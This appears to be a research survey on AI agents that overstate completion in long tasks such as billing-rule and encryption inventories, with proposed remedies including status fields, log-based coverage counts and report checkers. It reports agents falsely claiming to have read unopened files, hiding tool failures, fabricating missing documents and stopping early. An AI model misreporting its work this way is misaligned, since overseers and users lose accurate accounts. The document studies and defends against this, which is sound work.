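*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents as patient advocates on long tasks of up to 150 actions each. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still undone, and 219 reached the action limit. The agents had nearly always started the work. Of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome.

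An agent is especially likely to stop early when it has found something that looks like an answer. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on a hard set of tasks in which the best product was deep in the search results. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that met the stated requirements but was not the best. Across the benchmark, agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. A billing agent could likewise stop searching after it finds one late-fee exemption.

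Questions with several conditions cause a similar problem. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that search agents often treat such a question as settled although some of its conditions are unverified or violated. They call this "illusory completion". The patterns behind it include asserting that a condition holds without support, overlooking evidence against it, and stopping the search too soon.

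*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that examines each step of an agent's search instead of only the final answer. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites a SeekBench finding that search agents trained by trial and error answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of cases. *DoGBench* also cites work showing that models may use superficial stopping rules, such as the number of turns so far, instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

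### Newer models

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which OverclaimBench did not include. The task was much like compiling an inventory. Each agent had to find every document of a certain type in a large collection, such as all medical papers that report a particular drug reaction. The ten full collections held between 4,676 and 290,956 documents. In the main test, each agent searched random halves of these collections.

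The two GPT agents mostly read a small sample, wrote search rules and ran the rules over the rest. They found 62.8 and 69.6 percent of the target documents. In 184 of their 200 runs, they did not disclose in the final message that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among subagents and found 81.9 percent. It reported that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned some narrower limitation in another 27. Disclosure still varies widely among the newest models, though the agents ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference.

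The agents could judge individual documents well. Given a sample of 100 documents per task, half of them targets, all three scored about 93 or 94 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. But as the collections grew from 10 percent of their full size to 100 percent, the GPT agents' recall fell from above 80 percent to about 50 percent, because they relied more on rules and read less. In the largest collection, GPT-6.1 Sol's tools never showed it any text from 98.9 percent of the documents.

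Zhang and colleagues also had an ordinary program feed every document to a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. It found 80.8 percent of the targets for $29, while Opus 5.5 found 81.9 percent for $317. The cheap method raised more false alarms, but a stronger model could check its results. For the utility, a program that opens all 400 files in turn would also remove the need to ask the agent whether it opened them.

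Some of these models look much better in tests of other kinds of misreporting. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in e-mail, shopping and payment apps, with added pressure such as an order from a supposed authority or a corrupted file. Among the runs it could classify, a judging model found misleading reports in 1.7 percent of GPT-6 Astra's, 24.8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

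Opus 5 misled readers in 59 percent of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The tasks in *AgentDecept*, by contrast, took 16 turns on average and usually centered on a specific event, such as a failed e-mail. In a long review, no single event alerts the agent to the files it never opened. A model that reports failed e-mails accurately may therefore still claim to have read files that it skipped.

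### Reports after a tool fails

The agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their work. An agent whose tool breaks may not be able to, and an accurate report has to include the failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tests 11 models on 200 tasks of this kind. The table gives the average rates.

| Situation | What the agent did without disclosing it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
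| No tool could open the attached file | Answered anyway | 62.5% |
| The file opened but lacked the answer | Answered anyway | 76.4% |
| The file would not open, but a similarly named one did | Used the other file | 53.6% |
| The document to download did not exist | Wrote a fake version and saved it | 45.0% |

The third situation could easily arise in an audit. If the current tariff spreadsheet will not open and an old text version is in the same folder, an agent might take prices from the old version and cite the current spreadsheet. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the measured rates are probably out of date.

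Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, examined whether the way a tool fails affects a model's honesty. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from invented company systems, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if the model gave a value that the tool's output did not support, or refused for a made-up reason. The rate of dishonest responses was 14.1 percent over 688 questions.

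When the tool returned an error or timed out, the rate was zero. When it reported success but returned unusable text instead of the value, the rate was 45.3 percent for the word "REDACTED" and 23.3 percent for garbled text. These figures include cases in which the model passed the unusable text on as the answer, so some of the responses are less harmful than the label suggests. A customer told that the balance is "#Zx!!" will know that something is wrong. The main test used one older model, and its judge came from the same family.

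In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call, such as a crashed test run, and the models still claimed an unsupported success in 22.8 percent of responses. Most of those claims came from particular kinds of request. In the first three models tested, the rate was close to zero with neutral requests, which agrees with the zero reported by Sethi and colleagues. It rose to 85 percent when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure.

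A required answer format also explains part of the high rates of unreported failures that Guo and colleagues found. When they removed the format from tasks with unreadable or unhelpful files, these rates fell from 88–95 percent to 48–73 percent in the three models they retested. An audit form that accepts only "compliant" or "not compliant" would constrain an agent in the same way.

### Possible causes

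Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for overclaiming, but OverclaimBench did not test either of them.

One possible reason agents overstate how much they inspected is that training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores an agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Suppose two agents each read 340 of 400 programs. If the grader sees only their final reports, "I reviewed all 400 programs" may score higher than "I reviewed 340". Training would then discourage agents from disclosing what they left unread. In support of this explanation, Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts.

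The other explanation is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If the training tasks were short enough that the agent always finished them, the goal of doing the work and the goal of reporting it as done would have earned the same reward. The difference would appear only later, on a task long and tedious enough for the agent to skip part of it.

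The two explanations call for different fixes. If graders reward false reports, the graders need access to the record of what the agent did. If training tasks were too easy, developers need longer ones that agents sometimes fail to finish. A third possibility, compatible with either explanation, is that a single score for a whole run reinforces everything in it, including a false sentence at the end of otherwise good work.

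*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* provides some indirect evidence. Reinforcement learning raised the share of web searches that an agent completed from 50.7 to 96.0 percent, but its score for finding the right items rose only from 0.25 to 0.45 out of 1. This difference is consistent with training that favored apparent success, but the agent may also have just run out of turns less often.

Agents' instructions may also contribute. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents, and none of them specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

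Agents' failure to report a gap does not seem to come only from failing to notice it. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, showed GPT-5.6 Sol logs of an agent's work in which a broad database query had never returned. In a billing example, the agent had January's figures but was still waiting for the full year's when the user asked about the full year. When Rocchia asked directly whether any results were missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs. When it answered the user's question instead, it gave the narrower figures without mentioning the missing results in 73 of 100 cases.

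### Measured remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask the agent for an accurate report. Several studies tried this, and some also required it to fill in set fields.

| Study | Remedy | What it measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Instruction not to guess and to report problems | Failures not disclosed, three models | 64–83% | 25–50% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Instruction to disclose limits | False claims of success | 22.8% | 9.3% |
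| Zhu and colleagues | Four required fields | False claims of success | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Required status line | Dishonest responses | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Rocchia | "Be honest in your response." | Answers that omit the gap | 73% | 9% |
| Rocchia | Structured record after the answer | Answers that omit the gap | 73% | 70% |

Instructions helped in every study but left many failures undisclosed. The two best results came from requiring the agent to state its status. Zhu and colleagues required four fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write a line before its answer marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED. Asking the model to check the tool's output, without requiring that line, reduced dishonest responses only to 6.5 percent. The line probably works because it gives the model an accepted alternative to answering.

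Both studies gave the models only failed tool calls, so they do not show how often the same instructions would make an agent reject a good result. An agent that did this would record gaps in its inventory that don't exist.

Rocchia's structured record did much worse, although it had a section for unresolved matters. In about 70 percent of the logs, the model wrote there that nothing was open while the query was still pending. The record never mentioned a gap that the answer had left out. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues showed the model a failure and little else, while Rocchia's logs also contained an earlier result that looked like an answer. A long audit is more like Rocchia's logs, so an agent could wrongly enter "none" in a field for gaps.

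Even the instruction "Be honest in your response." succeeded only partly. Most of the improved answers mentioned the missing data as a caveat but still gave the narrower figures. Only 8 percent told the user that the question could not yet be answered, and a human check found the judge unreliable for that category. Rocchia also wrote the record format that the experiment tested, and disclosed this.

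Developers can also train models to admit failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. GPT-5's results in the study by Guo and colleagues suggest that its training against deception helped in some situations. When a document it was asked to download did not exist, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem, while the other ten models hid it in 43 to 83 percent of cases. But when GPT-5 could not open an attached file, it answered without disclosing the failure 62.5 percent of the time, exactly the average.

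The later GPT-5.6 models misled readers in 93.6 percent of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. This may be because OpenAI had rewarded admissions on impossible tasks, while these reviews were only long. None of these studies compared the same model with and without that training, so its effect is uncertain.

Another remedy, Ko and colleagues' LiveLedger, tracks the status of each condition while a search agent works, so it does not depend on what the agent chooses to disclose at the end. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* reports that LiveLedger reduced insufficiently verified answers by up to 26.5 percent and improved accuracy by up to 11.6 percent. A billing agent could keep a similar list of the 400 programs and mark each one when it opens it.

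A second model can also compare the finished report with the record of the work. Yang and colleagues, who studied the real coding sessions, built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were on the researchers' list. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model caught 60 percent. The checker looks for specific problems, such as an agent presenting a successful test of one component as proof that the whole system works. For the utility, it could compare "I reviewed all 400 programs" with the tool calls and find the 60 that the agent never opened. It could not find the hardship trigger, because the trigger appears in neither the report nor the record.

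## Writing an inventory that states its own limits

An auditing agent cannot list a rule it never saw, but it can write its report so that nobody mistakes the list for a complete one. "The agent found 300 billing rules" invites that mistake, because a reader cannot tell whether the agent looked for triggers and found none or never looked. A scope statement at the top of the report prevents this. For the invented utility, it might read:

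```
Purpose       List every rule that can change a customer's bill
Set           The six parts of the billing system that the utility
              named on 1 December 2026
Programs      Agent read 340 of 400 in full
Settings      Agent read all 86 rows on 2 December
Jobs          Agent listed all 137 (two pages of up to 100 rows)
Triggers      Account AUDIT_RO saw none, but it lacks the TRIGGER
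              privilege, so the number is unknown
Library       Not inspected: no source code
Fraud model   Not inspected: the vendor gave no access
```

Someone who knows of a seventh part, such as a refund spreadsheet kept by the accounts department, can see from the second line that the agent left it out. The account name and page size matter because the same query can return a different list if either changes. The dates matter because an administrator may change a setting the next day.

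The statement gives no overall percentage, because nobody knows how many triggers the database has or how many rules the library contains.

### Coverage from tool logs

The agent should not supply the figure of 340 programs read, because agents often claim to have read files they skipped. The harness already logs every tool call and its output, so a short script can compare that log with the list of 400 programs and write the count into the report. The script should count the lines that reached the model and include the logs of any subagents. The model may still have misread what it received.

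Somebody also has to finalize the list of 400 programs before the work starts. Otherwise, an agent that skipped 60 could report on "340 programs" and appear to have covered everything. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, tested this precaution on experiments with AI agents. They signed a list of 30 simulated sales before running any of them, and each finished sale produced a signed record. Their checking program passed the experiment on coverage when it had all 30 records, but when they withheld one, it returned "inconclusive coverage" instead of passing the other 29.

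In a third check, Zhu and Chang kept all 30 records but withheld the private evidence behind them. Coverage still passed, but the program could no longer confirm the economic results. The utility could have the same problem if it logged which programs the agent opened but deleted the output, because nobody could then recheck a rule.

The extra records added only 0.021 percent to the models' running time. But one operator controlled every role in the trial, and the method cannot detect a sale that was never listed. Similarly, if nobody lists the fraud model as part of the billing system, the agent can ignore it without leaving a gap in the records.

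### A status for each entry

Each entry in the inventory also needs a status. Reversa's labels *confirmed* and *inferred* are enough for most audits, with a third, *not determined*, added for questions the available evidence cannot settle. One rule may need all three labels. For the late fee, the rate is confirmed and the meaning of exempt class M is inferred, but whether a trigger changes the fee stays *not determined* until the agent gets a full list of triggers.

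"Not determined" is easy to confuse with "no problem found", especially in a compliance audit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts when an auditor checks a rule against a log: comply, violate and undecidable. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, the verdict is undecidable, however many events the log holds. Suppose a manager must approve every write-off above $50, and the utility's log gives the amount of each write-off but not who approved it. The log cannot show whether the utility followed the rule, but the verdict does at least point to the remedy, which is to start recording the approver.

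A reader also has to be able to trace an entry to its evidence without rereading the whole log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that builds a map for this purpose. Conventional software first copies the agent's session, indexes every message and tool call, and records any transcript rows that are missing or that it does not recognize. A language model then groups the records into steps and draws labeled links between them, such as a file that "supports" a claim or a change that is "checked by" a test.

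In one of their two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. After its tests passed, the agent added a check for missing nodes and a second test. Its final message reported a single passing run. The map showed which test covered which behavior, so a reviewer could see how far the evidence for "it works" extended.

The links are the language model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can be incomplete or wrong, so the tool keeps the original records one click away. The researchers did not test whether reviewers catch more errors with the map. Because the map starts from claims the agent made, reviewers can use it to find listed rules that lack support but not rules the agent left out.

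### Known unknowns in software bills of materials

Software suppliers already exchange inventories with gaps. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a program, including the components inside those components. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, users can check their SBOMs for that component.

The US government's first baseline, *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2021), required authors to identify "known unknowns", or gaps named explicitly in the list. An author had to distinguish a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies were unknown. Readers were to assume that the data was incomplete unless the author stated that a component's direct dependencies were fully listed. The softbot's local closed-world information follows the same policy.

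In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in more than a dozen countries replaced that baseline with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Authors must now state whether missing information is unknown to them or whether they are withholding it. This tells readers whether to ask the author for the information or investigate it themselves. Authors must also name the tool they used, its version, and the stage at which they made the list. A list made from source code can differ from one made from the finished binary, because a compiler may pull in a different version of a component.

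The new baseline also sets a higher standard for a complete list, which should include every component at every depth so that readers can conclude that a new flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them. This closed-world reasoning is safe only if nothing is missing from the list. The required signature shows who made the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the baseline does not include methods for checking completeness. CISA suggests scanning the binary for components that the list omits.

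The two common file formats for these lists have labels for completeness. In CycloneDX, an author can mark a list as complete, incomplete or unknown, and can specify that an incomplete list covers only the author's own components or only other companies'. A separate value means the author did not specify completeness. According to the documentation of a Perl library on MetaCPAN, "unknown" usually means that a best effort was inconclusive, which is more informative than a blank.

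CycloneDX applies the labels separately to components and to the dependencies between them, so an author can declare one complete and the other not. The utility might write:

```
"compositions": [
  { "aggregate": "complete", "assemblies":   ["source-repo"] },
  { "aggregate": "unknown",  "dependencies": ["tariflib"]    }
]
```

The first line marks the list of the source repository's contents as complete, and the second marks the tariff library's dependencies as unknown.

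SPDX, the other format, uses NONE when the author asserts that there is nothing to list and NOASSERTION when the author makes no claim. An empty field would not distinguish the two. But NOASSERTION applies whether the author tried and failed to find out, never tried, or chose not to tell, so it merges the cases that the 2026 baseline separates. An agent that uses SPDX should add a comment saying which case applies.

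### Auditors' opinions when scope is limited

Financial auditors face the same problem when a client's records are missing or the client denies access. Under International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705), what they must do depends on how much the unchecked part could matter.

| If an error exists in the part the auditor could not check, it could be | The auditor issues |
|---|---|
| Material but confined to part of the accounts | A qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of that part |
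| Material and pervasive | A disclaimer, which gives no opinion on the accounts |

In both cases, the auditor must explain the reason and change the opinion's heading to "Qualified Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion", so even someone who reads only the heading learns that something is wrong. If the client imposed the limit, the auditor must first ask the client to remove it. If the client refuses and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor may have to resign.

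By this standard, a billing agent that could not read one rarely used form could qualify its report. If it could not read the tariff library, which calculates charges for most customers, it should disclaim any opinion on whether its list of rules is complete.

The analogy with financial auditing does not hold for partial results. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not approve individual parts of them in the same report, because readers could take that as contradicting the disclaimer. A partial inventory, however, is still useful. The agent's list of 137 scheduled jobs can be complete even if the agent knows nothing about the library, and the utility would lose good information if the agent withheld the list.

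### Counting what the evidence cannot decide

Azarang's *From Traceability to Justifiability* (August 2026) shows how much difference the "not determined" category can make. Azarang tried to check, from public evidence alone, whether software projects kept their promise to provide an attestation, a signed record that ties a published file to the process that built it.

Azarang fixed a set of 30 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub before collecting anything, and half of them were known users of attestation tools. The collection program archived 1,116 raw responses. Because such services can cut off results silently, every count had to state the set it covered, and every claim of absence had to state how far the search had gone. Anything that the evidence could not settle counted as undetermined. The results for the 15 known users were:

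| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| Published files have matching signed records | 5 |
| Published files have no signed record that the study could find | 2 |
| Undetermined | 8 |

Azarang found that five of the 15 projects kept their promise, which is 33 percent of all the projects and 71 percent of the seven that Azarang could check. If all eight undetermined projects also kept their promise, the share would be 87 percent. Giving only one of these percentages would mislead readers.

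Seven of the eight undetermined projects publish only source code on the page that Azarang examined. They publish their built files in package registries, which the study did not search. The first version of the results overlooked this and gave those seven projects, and two from the other half of the set, a definite lower grade. An outside check later revealed the mistake. Without the undetermined category, an audit would have reported nine failures because it looked in the wrong place.

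Azarang changed the rule after seeing the results, but discloses this in the study and preserves the earlier grades. Two rounds of grading gave the same result for only 19 of the 30 repositories, but the same five counted as successes in both.

Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that deliver software or run AI models and agents, looking for a default record containing a fingerprint of everything that determines an agent's behavior, such as the model version, instructions, tools and settings. None of the platforms documented one. Azarang listed the pages consulted for each absence, so anyone can disprove the finding by pointing to another page that describes such a record. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 do record a version number by default, but some of what that number refers to can change while the number stays the same. An auditing agent is one of the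 tools in an audit, so the utility should save the agent's exact instructions and settings with the report.

### Vulnerable encryption before the post-quantum switch

Many organizations are now compiling an inventory that needs all of this, a list of where they use cryptography that a large quantum computer could break. Most secure connections rely on such cryptography, including RSA and elliptic-curve key exchange. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published three replacements: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which are for digital signatures. An organization must find every use of the old methods before it can replace them. It has reason to hurry even though no such computer exists yet, because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it later.

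Executive Order 14412, signed in June 2026, requires US federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 for key exchange and by the end of 2031 for signatures (*Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries*, Bin Junaid, 2026). NIST's broader timetable, IR 8547, was still a draft in August 2026 (*Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness*, 2026).

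Each inventory entry should give the exact algorithm and key length, even for algorithms that quantum computers barely threaten. Researchers broke MD5 and SHA-1, two hash functions that were once widely used, with ordinary computers. If the same happens to another algorithm, an inventory that records only whether each item is "quantum-vulnerable" will be of little help.

NIST's draft guide to finding cryptography, SP 1800-38B, calls for three searches that provide different information: one of code under development, one of programs and libraries on computers in use, and one of network traffic.

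| Search | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | The method that two computers agreed on in an observed connection | Stored files, connections that did not occur during the scan, and clients that the scan did not imitate |
| Code and settings scan | The methods that source code and settings files name | Programs without source code, names that a program computes as it runs, and what a connection really uses |
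| Binary scan | The methods that a compiled file contains | Code that leaves no trace the scanner knows, and whether the program ever runs the code it finds |

**Network scans.** The method that protects a connection depends on both ends. In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) set up two websites behind one address on the web server nginx and turned on post-quantum protection for one of them. The server accepted the settings and displayed them when queried, but visitors to that site still got the old method because the other site's settings took precedence. Nobody had broken a rule, and the site worked normally.

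Han also tried six changes that removed post-quantum protection. Checking the settings file caught two of them, checking the server's own summary of its settings caught four, and only test connections caught all six. But the result of a test connection depends on the client. For SSH, a common system for remote logins, Han found two families of client that support different post-quantum methods, so a test with one can miss the loss of the other's method. A client that supports both can also miss the loss, because it can switch to the method that remains. A network entry therefore has to name the clients the agent tried.

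Näther and Hirsch (2026), in *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, built a scanner that looks for cryptography in source code, settings and key files. It found 130 of the 197 known uses in a test set, a recall of 66 percent. Of the 67 misses, 43 came from counting the same use differently and 24 were real gaps in detection. Excluding the counting differences raises recall to 84 percent.

They then scanned ten working services. In under six minutes, the scanner read 57,610 files and found 370 items, of which 52 were candidates for replacement. It found everything on a list that the researchers had compiled by hand, but they do not claim complete coverage because the list was partial. The scanner reads only Ruby and Go, and it cannot work out an algorithm name that a program computes as it runs. It would find no calls to encryption routines in the utility's COBOL programs, and an agent that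 reported "none found" without naming the supported languages would badly mislead its readers.

**Binary scans.** Scanners that search compiled files for the names of routines fail when a company has removed those names. Bin Junaid searched instead for the tables of numbers that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use in their calculations, which compilers leave intact even when they rearrange a program's instructions. The method identified the algorithms in all 128 test cases. Among 6,224 binaries on a working Linux system, it found twelve uncatalogued programs with ML-KEM. Several had acquired it through Go's standard library without the knowledge of the projects that distribute them.

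This method detects the replacement algorithm, but the migration inventory needs to list the old ones. It is most useful for checking a vendor's claim that a program has already switched. A positive result shows that the file contains ML-KEM, but the program may still contain RSA and use it for every connection.

### Three sample entries

Suppose the utility asks its agent for an encryption inventory. These entries are invented, like the utility, and show one item with each status.

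```
Item       Key exchange on the payment website
Status     CONFIRMED: X25519, an elliptic-curve method (vulnerable)
Evidence   Test connections on 7 December 2026 with two clients that
           support ML-KEM. The server chose X25519 both times.
Conflict   The settings file turns on ML-KEM for this site.
Limits     The agent did not try other clients.
To close   Repeat the test with the ten most common clients in the
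           server log.
```

An agent that read only the settings file would have listed this site as protected. The test connections are better evidence than the file of what visitors get, but the agent records the disagreement between them in the entry because it shows the administrator where to look for the fault.

```
Item       Signature on the nightly payment file for the bank
Status     INFERRED: RSA, 2,048-bit key (vulnerable)
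Evidence   PAYSEND, line 212, takes the method from the setting
           SIGN_ALG. The test database has the value RSA2048.
Limits     The live database may have a different value.
To close   An administrator reads SIGN_ALG in the live database.
```

This one takes a minute to settle, so the agent should ask before it finishes the report.

```
Item       Protection of the key that unlocks customer backups
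Status     NOT DETERMINED
Evidence   None. The vendor supplied the backup program as a binary
           without routine names. A name search found nothing, and
           would have found nothing even if the program used RSA.
Data       Customer records that must stay secret for ten years
To close   The vendor names the method, and an analyst checks the
           answer against the binary.
```

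The third entry explains why the empty search result proves nothing. Without that explanation, a reader might find "name search: no results" reassuring.

### Whether anybody reads the gaps

One practical objection is that a real inventory could have hundreds of undetermined items, and a manager who receives 40 pages of caveats may read none of them. An agent could also attach the same general warning to every entry so that it can't be blamed for any omission.

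Some evidence supports the objection. Of the 370 items that Näther and Hirsch found, the scanner flagged 91 as having a weakness, but only about three in ten of those flags required action. Many of the flags concerned an old method that a program used for harmless tasks such as labeling a temporary file. People who must check seven false leads for every three real ones are likely to stop checking. Software that reads the results may never receive the detail. Han examined the five summary results that security scanners pass on to other software. Across seven setups that lost post-quantum protection, none of the five changed, although the scanners had identified which method each connection used.

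If the agent left the gaps out, the manager would make decisions as if the list were complete. It is better to rank them by consequence, as *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* suggests for encryption. The paper's proposed score rises when a vulnerable method protects data that must stay secret for a long time, when many sites share the same component, or when the method is hard to replace. It falls only when the inventory is current and somebody has tested a way to migrate. On that basis, the backup key would come first among the three sample entries, even though the agent knows least about it.

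For the billing rules, the agent could rank gaps by how many bills each could affect. Suppose the utility sends 200,000 bills a month.

| Gap | Bills it could change in a month | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that the account cannot see | 200,000 | An administrator grants one privilege, in minutes |
| 60 unread programs | 200,000 | The agent reads them, in about an hour |
| Tariff library | 140,000 | An analyst decompiles it and checks the result against past charges, in days or weeks |
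| Fraud model | 900 | The vendor supplies a test copy |

The agent should close the first two gaps before it delivers anything. The report can then open with the larger of the two that remain: "This list leaves out any rules inside the tariff library, which calculates charges on 140,000 bills a month." ISA 705 similarly reserves the most prominent warning for limits that could affect the accounts as a whole.

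An agent can get the ranking wrong if it guesses what a gap contains. Before anyone has seen the hardship trigger, for example, it might assume that the triggers only record changes and rank them last. The figures in the table avoid this error because they measure what each part could reach, and a trigger on `charges` can alter any charge, whatever it actually does.

Statuses also let software act on a gap without anyone reading the report. The utility could set its migration plan to keep the old billing system running as long as any undetermined item could change more than 1,000 bills a month. Azarang argues that release records need a similar check that can block a new version from going live when the evidence is missing.

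There is little direct evidence on how people respond to ranked gaps in an agent's report. The encryption score still needs testing against real outcomes, according to its own paper. The utility could run a small test by giving some reviewers a ranked list and others an unranked one, then counting how many in each group ask about the tariff library.
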